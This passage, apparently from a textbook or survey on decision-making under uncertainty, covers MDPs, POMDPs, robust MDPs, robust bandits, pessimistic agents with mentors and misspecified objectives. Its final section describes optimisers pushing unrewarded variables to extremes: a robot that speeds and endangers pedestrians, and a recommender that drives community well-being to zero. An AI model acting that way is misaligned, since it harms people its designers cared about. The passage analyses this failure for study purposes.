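Ordinary conditioning rescales each distribution separately, which loses information about how well each one predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50 per cent and another gave it 1 per cent, both count equally afterwards. In the infra-Bayesian update, the agent's remaining choices can change the total under the second distribution by only a fiftieth as much as under the first. Without the offset, the second distribution's small total would make it look like the worst case, even if its expected return was high in the branches that didn't happen. When the set has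 only one member, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, and infra-Bayesianism mainly adds its use in a theory of learning. A drawback of the rule compared with Bayes' rule is that the agent can't update until it knows its goal and what it would have done in the other branches, because the offset depends on g. Two robots with the same beliefs and evidence but different goals will store different things after updating. That conflicts with the proposal of Dubois, Prade and Smets to keep knowledge representation separate from decision-making.

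It may also seem odd for the agent to care about a tails branch that it knows did not happen. Elga would presumably object, as he did to plans that require an agent to treat a bet differently because it refused an earlier one. Whether the agent should care depends on whose standards it should meet. Designers who choose a worst-case guarantee before the robot sets off want it to secure that guarantee, and a robot that recalculates the worst case after every observation may not do so. But if the designers expect the robot to understand its situation better later than they do now, they have less reason to hold it to their original calculation.

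## Planning over many steps

The robot's decisions so far have ended after one or two steps. A real delivery takes many more, and each action changes the situation the robot faces next. Listing every plan soon becomes impossible. With two actions per step, there are over a million fixed sequences of 20 steps, and far more plans that react to what happens along the way. Planning programs avoid listing them all by working out how good each situation is and reusing the answer wherever that situation comes up.

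Suppose the robot has to get through a closed door. Each push opens the door with probability 0.9, whatever happened on earlier pushes.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for every step and a table of transition probabilities. In the table, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The robot always knows its present state but not which state its next action will lead to.

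Let v(s) be the largest expected total of rewards, discounted by γ, that the robot can get from state s onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the door, a reward of −1 per push makes the quickest policy the best one. Let γ be 1, and let the value of an open door be 0. The value of the closed door is then

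v = 0.9 × (−1 + 0) + 0.1 × (−1 + v) = −1 + 0.1v

so v is −1/0.9, and the robot can expect to need about 1.11 pushes.

When there are many states, a program can use value iteration, which starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats this with each result. Starting from 0, the value of the closed door becomes −1, then −1.1, then −1.11. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Taking the best action in each state under the final values gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness.

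Suppose there is also a side entrance, and the detour takes as much effort as 1.5 pushes. The robot should push, because opening the door takes an average of only 1.11 pushes. It should take the detour only if the probability that a push opens the door is below 2/3.

### Belief states

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot always tell which state it is in. The defining restriction, given in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), is that a strategy must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to the agent.

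The robot can summarise its history in a belief state b, which gives each state a probability. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

where the sum runs over the old states s. The sum predicts where the action has led, and the rest is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot sees the door only through a camera that is right 80 per cent of the time, and pushing an open door leaves it open.

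| Event | Probability that the door is open |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| First push | 0.90 |
| Camera reports "closed" | 0.69 |
| Second push | 0.97 |
| Camera reports "open" | 0.99 |

The third row is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26. If driving into a closed door is as bad as 10 pushes, driving on then has an expected loss of about 3.1 pushes, while pushing again before driving has an expected loss of about 1.3. If the camera had reported "open" after the first push, the chance that the door was closed would have been less than 3 per cent, and the robot should have driven on.

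A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still holds. But even if a door has only two states, there are infinitely many possible beliefs about it, so a program can't store a value for each one.

### Planning with sets of states

A set-based planner stores only the possible results of each action, such as {open, closed} for pushing the closed door. If the robot can't see the state, each action replaces every state in its set with all the states the action could lead to from there, and each observation then removes members as before. These are the two steps of the belief update without the weights. Like the sensor at the bridge, the unreliable camera removes nothing, so the set stays {open, closed} after the first push.

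Some plans work without any sensing. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) defines conformant planning as finding a sequence of actions that is guaranteed to reach the goal despite the nondeterminism. For example, the robot might face a different door, which opens either when pushed or when pulled. The robot doesn't know which, but the wrong action does nothing, so the sequence "push, pull, drive through" always works. If the wrong action jams the door instead, no fixed sequence is guaranteed to work. The robot then needs a plan that branches on an observation, such as reading the sign on the door and doing what it says.

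When the robot can see the state, a planner can find guaranteed plans by working backwards. It marks the goal, then marks every state in which some action leads only to marked states, and repeats this until nothing changes. This method fails for the original door. A push may leave the door closed, so the planner can mark "closed" only if "closed" is already marked. No plan of bounded length is certain to open this door, because any number of pushes might fail. Three failures in a row have a probability of only one in a thousand, but the set of possible outcomes doesn't include probabilities.

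*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution. A weak plan has a chance of success, and a strong plan is guaranteed to succeed. A strong cyclic plan, such as "push until the door opens", allows trial and error. At every point it must still be possible for the plan to finish, and it can finish only if it has reached the goal.

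Such a plan is sure to succeed only if retries are fair, meaning that a result that stays possible on every attempt eventually happens. A fixed probability of 0.9 ensures this, since the chance of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. But suppose each push wedges the door more tightly, so that the chances of opening it are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every push could work, yet there is about a 29 per cent chance that the door never opens. If the designers describe a push only as something that "may or may not" open the door, a planner can't distinguish a stiff door from a locked one, and the robot may push a locked door for ever.

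Strong cyclic planning also does not account for how long success takes. It accepts "push until the door opens" whether a push works nine times in ten or once in a thousand, although the door takes 1,000 pushes on average in the second case. A planner that requires a strong plan sends the robot to the side entrance in both cases.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Suppose the designers know only that each push opens the door with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. A robust MDP replaces each row of transition probabilities with a set of them, here written C(s, a), and applies Γ-maximin at every step:

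v(s) = max over a of min over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

At the door, the lowest probability that a push works is 0.5, so a robust planner plans for an average of 2 pushes and takes the detour, which is equivalent to 1.5 pushes. If the range started at 0, the worst case would be that every push fails, as it is for the set-based planner.

The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Both papers used statistical confidence regions to choose the sets. If the sets have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy's true expected reward has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no lower than the calculated worst case.

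In the technical report *Robust dynamic programming*, which preceded his paper, Iyengar (2002) tested the method on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. With 95 per cent confidence regions, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, but he called the experiments preliminary, and random problems may not resemble a delivery route.

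### Rectangularity

The robust equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the model is rectangular, meaning that any probabilities allowed for one state and action can be combined with any allowed for the others, just as any horizontal position in a rectangle can be combined with any vertical one.

Suppose the robot has to pass through two doors at opposite ends of a draughty corridor. Wind that helps one door open makes the other harder to open, so if the first opens with probability p, the second opens with probability 1.45 − p, where p is between 0.5 and 0.95. A rectangular model leaves out this link, so its worst case is 2 + 2 = 4 expected pushes. But both doors can't be at their worst together, and the true worst case is 1/0.5 + 1/0.95, or about 3.05. If a detour around both doors took as much effort as 3.5 pushes, a robot using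 the rectangular model would wrongly choose the detour.

Iyengar shows how large this effect can be with a version of Ellsberg's single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A rectangular model behaves as if one urn determined whether the ball is green and, if it is not, a separate urn determined whether it is red or blue. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, red can then have any probability from 1/9 to 1, instead of exactly 1/3.

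Rectangularity also lets the probabilities change every time the robot returns to the same door. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the next visit, but less so for fast data networks. He proved that allowing these changes does not affect the worst case of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It matters for a robot that could learn from earlier visits.

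In a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément, a robot has two switches. One always opens a door and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It presses one switch a day and earns 1 point if the door opens, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day.

| What the model allows | Best guaranteed total | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch may be dead, whatever the other does | 0 | Any policy |
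| Exactly one switch works, or any mixture of the two cases | 5 | Toss a coin every day |
| Exactly one switch works | 9.5 | Toss a coin once, then use the switch that works |

The first model is sa-rectangular, meaning the sets for different actions are independent, so it loses the link between the switches. The second is s-rectangular, which requires independence only between states. It is also convex, so it includes a case where each switch works at random half the time, which makes memory useless. The third model leaves out such mixtures, so the robot gains by remembering what happened on the first day.

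Without rectangularity, values for individual states may no longer be enough to find the best policy. Suppose the wind is a number p between 0 and 1. At the north door, the robot earns 1 − p whatever it does. At the south door, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. A robot that starts at the south door should refuse the gamble, which is worth −1 if p is 0. But if a fair coin decides where the robot starts, always refusing the gamble guarantees an expected reward of only 0, because p may be 1. Taking the gamble on half of the south-door starts gives 1/4 whatever p is, because the gamble's expected reward rises with p while the north door's reward falls.

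The best action at the south door therefore depends on whether the robot might have started at the north door. Dynamic consistency is lost again, because a robot that recalculated at the south door would abandon its plan. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls problems without rectangularity "very unwieldy", because they lack the contracting Bellman update that makes value iteration converge. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) mentions one compromise, r-rectangularity, which builds the transition probabilities by mixing factors that vary independently, so different states can share a factor.

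### Computational cost

Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A method is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though the program may need exponential time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The table assumes that the input lists every state separately.

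| Problem | What the planner keeps track of | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One state | Polynomial time |
| Guaranteed plan, visible state | One state | Polynomial time |
| Guaranteed plan, no sensing | A set of states | In PSPACE |
| Guaranteed plan, partial sensing | A set of states | At most exponential time |
| POMDP, no more steps than states | A belief | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, unlimited steps | A belief | Undecidable |
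| Robust MDP, s-rectangular with linear limits | One state | In PSPACE |
| Robust MDP, not rectangular | Depends on the model | NP-hard |

A set-based planner can in principle try every non-empty set of states, since n states give only 2ⁿ − 1 of them, but a Bayesian planner faces infinitely many possible beliefs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that POMDPs with a limited number of steps are among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Madani, Hanks and Condon later proved that with unlimited steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Discounting makes approximation possible, because rewards far enough in the future add very little to the total.

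For robust MDPs without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors in which the robot earns a reward only at its home state. An imaginary opponent chooses the transitions, within limits that link all the states, to keep the robot away from home. The opponent does best with a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning home. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether a map has such a tour, and deciding that is a well-known NP-hard problem.

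Rectangular problems are much easier, but how much computation they take depends on the shape of the sets. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, studied sa-rectangular models in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. To find the worst case for an action, their algorithm sorts the possible next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until it reaches the limits. They proved that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial bound without proof, but the method it relied on can create exponentially many actions.

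*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) gives similar bounds for sets that limit the sum of the errors, and hardness results for several other ways of measuring the error. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves the table's PSPACE bound for s-rectangular sets with linear limits. In Iyengar's experiments, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

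### Sampling and learned values

Every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. When there are too many states to list, even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is too slow. Set-based planners can reduce this problem by describing large sets of states with compact formulas. *MBP*, by Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a planner that does this with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge repeated parts of a formula.

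Probabilistic planners can use sampling. If a program simulates 100 robots at the door and averages the number of pushes, the result will typically be within about 0.04 of 1.11. That accuracy depends on how much the results vary, not on how many states the model has. When the state is hidden, the program can approximate the belief with a thousand imagined states. It moves each one forward at random, then resamples them, favouring those that fit the latest observation. "Point-based" planners calculate values for only a sample of beliefs and estimate the rest from these.

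A program can also replace the table of values with a formula that has adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. After each real or simulated step, it adjusts the parameters to bring v(s) closer to the target r + γv(s′). If the current value of the closed door is −1, a successful push gives a target of −1, and a failed push gives −1 + (−1) = −2. One push in ten fails, so the targets average −1.1 without the program being given the 0.9 probability of success. Value iteration would have used that probability to calculate the same number.

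Recent work on robust POMDPs must handle hidden states and uncertain probabilities together. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) treats the uncertainty as a discrete set of possible models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) replaces exact beliefs with limited-memory policies, which it improves by gradient steps. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) and *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) connect these problems to games in which the players can't fully observe the state.

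Sampling estimates averages better than worst cases. A thousand simulated trips on the long road would miss the one-in-a-million derailment about 99.9 per cent of the time. Missing it hardly affects the estimated average, but may lead a maximin planner to choose the wrong route. A planner that uses learned values picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour actions whose values the network has overestimated. These errors can be large in states unlike those the network was trained on.

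## Learning when every hypothesis may be wrong

A robust planner is safe only within the limits its designers chose. If they assumed each push has a 0.5 to 0.95 chance of opening the door, and the true chance is 0.3, the calculated worst case is no guarantee. Bayesian learning depends on a similar condition, called realizability: the true environment must be among the hypotheses the agent considers. Hutter's bound on prediction errors is ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The bound is finite for any positive w, but it is infinite if the true environment is missing from the hypotheses, because w is then 0.

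### Why the true environment is missing

Designers can write an exact hypothesis about a die, but an exact hypothesis about the city where a robot operates would have to cover every computer in the city, including the robot's own. The robot would then need to hold a complete model of its memory inside that same memory and still have room for everything else. Aryal and colleagues conclude that no hypothesis class small enough to compute with can contain an exact hypothesis about such an environment.

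*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a further problem that arises when learners face each other. Two players, Alice and Bob, each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. To do well against everything in H, Alice may need a strategy that is not in H, and if she uses it, Bob's assumption is false. Adding her strategy to H may not help, because doing well against the larger class may require yet another strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a general, natural class that contains learners that do well against it, and it is still open. A universal prior does not solve it, because the prior covers environments that a computer can simulate, and no computer can calculate the prior itself. A world with a second agent that uses the prior therefore falls outside the class.

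### Confidence in a false hypothesis

Suppose two delivery robots meet every day at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. If our robot drives on, it gains 1 point when the other robot yields and loses 1 when it doesn't. Waiting is worth 0, so our robot should drive on only if the other is more likely than not to yield. It considers two hypotheses, that the other robot yields on 60 per cent of days or on 20 per cent, and gives each a probability of 1/2. In fact the other robot yields on 45 per cent of days. If it yields on 45 of the first 100 days, the odds in favour of 60 per cent are

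(0.6/0.2)⁴⁵ × (0.4/0.8)⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000 to 1

Our robot is now practically certain of a false hypothesis. It drives on every day, loses 0.1 points a day on average, and becomes more confident as the losses continue. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, since 60 per cent fits the record better than 20 per cent. In learning problems, regret usually means the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. Here it grows linearly with the number of days.

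A wider prior corrects this error. If our robot spreads its prior evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, its estimate will soon settle near 45 per cent and it will wait. But suppose the other robot reacts to ours, yielding if our robot waited the day before and refusing if it drove on. No fixed chance describes this behaviour. With the even prior, our robot repeats a six-day cycle in which it gains a point, loses a point on each of the next two days, and then waits for three days. The other robot yields on half of the days, so our robot becomes more and more certain that the chance is one-half, while losing a net one point every six days. It could have lost nothing by always waiting, or gained a point every two days by alternating between waiting and driving on.

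An environment can also react to what an agent is going to do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a smaller sum. A predictor puts money in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. Aryal and colleagues put $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. Taking only the closed box is then better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Their infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy, but they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

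### The trap bandit

Their main test of learning is a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally gives −1,000 points. The published regrets imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trap had a 1 per cent chance of going off at each pull. A pull of the trapped arm is then worth −9.3 points on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm.

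The worst-case agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave more reward, but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had priors over both. A greedy Bayesian always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. A Bayesian that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
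|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Worst-case | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

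The Bayesians with the wrong prior could hardly have corrected it in time. The trap goes off on only 1 per cent of pulls, and each uneventful pull is slight evidence that the world is safe, so they could learn of the danger only from a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is about 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent in the experiment.

The prior had to be very wrong to cause this. Let q be the agent's probability that the world is risky. An agent that knows which arm gives more reward expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it prefers the higher-reward arm only if q is below 0.04. A Bayesian with a q of 0.5 would have been cautious too. Every agent's hypotheses also included the truth, so the experiment tested a bad prior, not a failure of realizability.

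In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. It typically pulled the better-paying arm once and the other arm 99 times, giving up 0.4 points on each of those 99 pulls. Because it avoided the arm that might be trapped, it gathered almost no evidence that the arm was safe. Its regret therefore grows linearly with the number of pulls, and would be about 400 after 1,000 pulls.

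Aryal and colleagues ran another test in which the agent knew only the range of each arm's reward probability. One arm gave 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, and an adversary might control them. The worst-case agent always took the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points per pull. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents who were certain that each probability was at a particular end of its range. A Bayesian certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 takes the first arm, and may average up to 0.5 points less per pull than the second arm would give. The worst-case agent can average at most 0.3 points less per pull than the first arm would give.

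But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also take the second arm, which pays 0.6 on average against 0.5 for the first. So would an agent using maximax or minimax regret. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer worst-case choice to other reasonable rules. The worst-case agent also learns nothing during the test. If the first arm paid more for a thousand rounds, the agent would still refuse it, since an adversary might be luring it there.

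The results come from a workshop paper, and the problems it studies all have a handful of outcomes and no changing state. Larger hypothesis classes, continuous states and decisions over several steps have not yet been tried.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

A hypothesis doesn't have to describe everything. For example, "if our robot waits today, the other will yield tomorrow with a probability of at least 0.9" can be true even if the other robot reacts in complicated ways, because it leaves open what happens on all other days. It is also useful, because if our robot treats "wait, then drive on" as a single arm, the hypothesis guarantees an average of at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points every two days.

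Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, built a theory of learning on hypotheses of this kind. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, called the problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits. A hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it and collects a reward r(x, y). The guaranteed value of an arm is its lower expectation. If v*(x) is the guaranteed value of arm x under the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

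R(T) = T · max v*(x) − the expected total reward

where the maximum is over the arms. The learner is competing with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. This is a modest standard. If the other robot always yields after our robot has waited, our robot can earn 1 point every two days and have negative regret, because the hypothesis guaranteed only 0.8.

A more common standard compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, but this can mislead when the environment reacts to the learner. In the six-day cycle, always driving on would have lost a point nearly every day, because the other robot yields only after a wait. The standard would count it as breaking even, because the other robot yielded on three days and refused on three.

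Kosoy's main illustration is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total number of trips but not the split. The learner can estimate the total from experience and choose timings that keep delays low even under the worst split.

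Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the observations. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes allow it to shrink the set substantially. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. If the optimism is justified, the learner receives the guaranteed value. Otherwise, outcomes that fall short of that value eventually rule the hypothesis out.

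### How fast a robust learner can learn

The bounds apply to hypotheses that restrict the average outcome by linear equations. Let Z be the number of unknown parameters that identify a hypothesis, and W the number of equations it imposes. Let R measure the size of the parameters. S is the sine of an angle that is small when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the range of possible outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes, Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than about

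Z² · (R/S) · √(WT)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. Because of the square root, four times as many rounds only double the bound on total regret, and the average shortfall per round halves. If there is a clear enough gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, regret grows only logarithmically.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduced the factor of Z² to Z, which for ten parameters is a reduction from 100 to 10. The paper's learner makes its forecasts with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the true one tends to profit when the forecasts fall outside its credal sets. Since the total money in the market is fixed, no bettor can profit forever, so the forecasts cannot fall outside those sets too often. Another bettor keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic by profiting when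 they overestimate the reward.

The same method applies to robust Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, if the learner acts in repeated episodes of fixed length. For T episodes, it improves the best earlier bound on regret from order T^(2/3) to order √T. With a million episodes and everything else equal, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

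In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which they could give a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T here, because the case includes ordinary bandit problems for which √T is the proven minimum. They first proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and they report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, used their notes to improve it to √T.

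Their result requires both the arms and the possible outcomes to form balls, meaning all points within some distance of a centre. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. This matters in practice because the distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, which is also a ball only when there are two outcomes. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations that define the hypotheses are slightly more complicated. In all these cases, calculating the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which that calculation is easy but learning is still hard.

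Robust bandits weaken the realizability assumption but still require some hypothesis on the list to be true. If every hypothesis implies that the other robot yields on at least 90 per cent of the days after a wait, and it yields on only 70 per cent, the bounds no longer apply.

The bounds also do not rule out a catastrophe. They grow with the difference between the best and worst rewards, so a learner can receive a single reward of −1,000 while learning and still satisfy them. If the designers of a trap-bandit learner listed "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses, a learner with Kosoy's kind of optimism would favour "safe" and pull the arm with the higher reward until the evidence ruled "safe" out. If they put both possibilities into one hypothesis, the learner would avoid that arm for ever. The theory does not determine which kinds of ignorance are worth the risk of removing, so the designers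 must decide.

### A pessimist with a mentor

A learner can instead be pessimistic about which hypothesis is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a Bayesian posterior over world-models, which are complete hypotheses about the environment. The agent selects world-models in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.

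Suppose the posterior assigns a probability of 0.90 to the bridge being sound, 0.06 to it being rusted and 0.04 to it being rotten. If β is 0.95, the agent considers "sound" and "rusted", and takes the long road because a rusted bridge would collapse. If β is 0.85, it considers only "sound" and crosses the bridge.

An agent this cautious explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a mentor model from its posteriors, and calculates the expected reward from following that mentor model in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

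Their performance theorem concerns any pair of a world-model and a mentor-model that the evidence never rules out, even in the limit. With probability 1, the agent's true expected reward eventually at least matches what that mentor would earn in that world. It follows that the agent eventually does at least as well as its real mentor, and that its probability of asking for help approaches 0. The theorem assumes that the models include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

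The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose choosing "heads" gives a reward of 1 and choosing "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses "heads" more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

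(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a copy of that model, altered so that all rewards are 0 after E happens, and c is the copy's prior weight divided by w. Until E happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to know what E is, so the theorem covers disasters that nobody has thought of.

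The theorem requires the class to contain every world-model up to some level of computational complexity, including the true one, and a program must be able to recognise E within a related limit. The level of pessimism may also have to be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the bound below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, because the evidence from this period can greatly increase the weight of the true model.

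The theorem applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties. A sufficiently pessimistic delivery robot would probably never be the first to use a new street, even if the street were safe and saved an hour. It would have to wait for the mentor to go there, and it asks the mentor less and less often.

Pessimism does not remove the need for realizability either, since both theorems assume that the true environment is in the model class. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as innocuous if the class is large enough to include every environment that a program can simulate, but the agent's calculations are then intractable. Their performance guarantee also puts no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the guaranteed level. They explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in completely general environments. If one of two doors will lock behind the robot for ever, and it can't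 find out which without going through, no learner can do well both when the first door is the trap and when the second is.

### When caution is worth its cost

Suppose a bold agent in the trap bandit keeps pulling the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe and then switches. By a rough calculation, over 100 pulls it loses about 609 points on average in a risky world and almost nothing in a safe one. A cautious agent loses about 40 points in a safe world and typically about 10 in a risky one. Caution is therefore better on average if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky.

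With 10,000 pulls, the bold agent's average loss in a risky world rises only to about 960, because it stops after the first catastrophe. The cautious agent's loss in a safe world rises to about 4,000, because it never finds out that the world is safe. Caution is now better only if more than about 80 per cent of worlds are risky. But if a catastrophe took away 100,000 points instead of 1,000, that threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. More pulls therefore favour boldness when the agent can survive its mistakes and learn from them, but only weakly when a single mistake outweighs everything it could gain.

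The best reason to use a worst-case rule is that the designers may not know which side of the threshold they are on. If they do know, they can get the same caution from a Bayesian by choosing a suitable prior.

Reliable information could make most of this caution unnecessary. In a safe world with 10,000 pulls, a truthful report that there is no trap would save the cautious agent about 4,000 points. Yet an agent that judges plans only by their worst case would give up no points for the report, for the same reason that the maximin robot refused to inspect the bridge. Cohen and Hutter's agent does ask for help, because it bases that decision on a random draw from its posterior. The possibility that the mentor knows something better can therefore affect the decision even when the worst case is bad.

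## When the objective itself is uncertain or incomplete

In the examples so far, the robot has been unsure about a bridge, a door or another robot, but never about its utilities. If the utilities are wrong, better information and planning can make the robot more effective at doing something nobody wanted. The simplest way to get the utilities wrong is to leave something out.

### Omitted variables

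Suppose the designers reward the robot for speed and forget about pedestrians. Each kilometre per hour is worth 2 points to them, but the danger to pedestrians grows with the square of the speed, v. The true value of a trip is

2v − v²/5

The reward contains only the first term, so the robot always drives at its top speed.

| Top speed (km/h) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
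| 15 | 30 | −15 |

The omission does no harm when the motor is weak, because 5 kilometres per hour is also the speed the designers would have chosen. It becomes harmful with a stronger motor, because leaving danger out of the reward is the same as giving it zero weight, so the robot accepts any amount of danger for the slightest gain in speed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argues more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them.

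*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this happens. In its example, the designers of a recommendation service care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell it to maximise only the first two. As it shifts resources towards those two, the total first rises to 20, when all four are 5, so designers who watched only the early results would think the objective was working. The total then falls to about 14.1, when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0.

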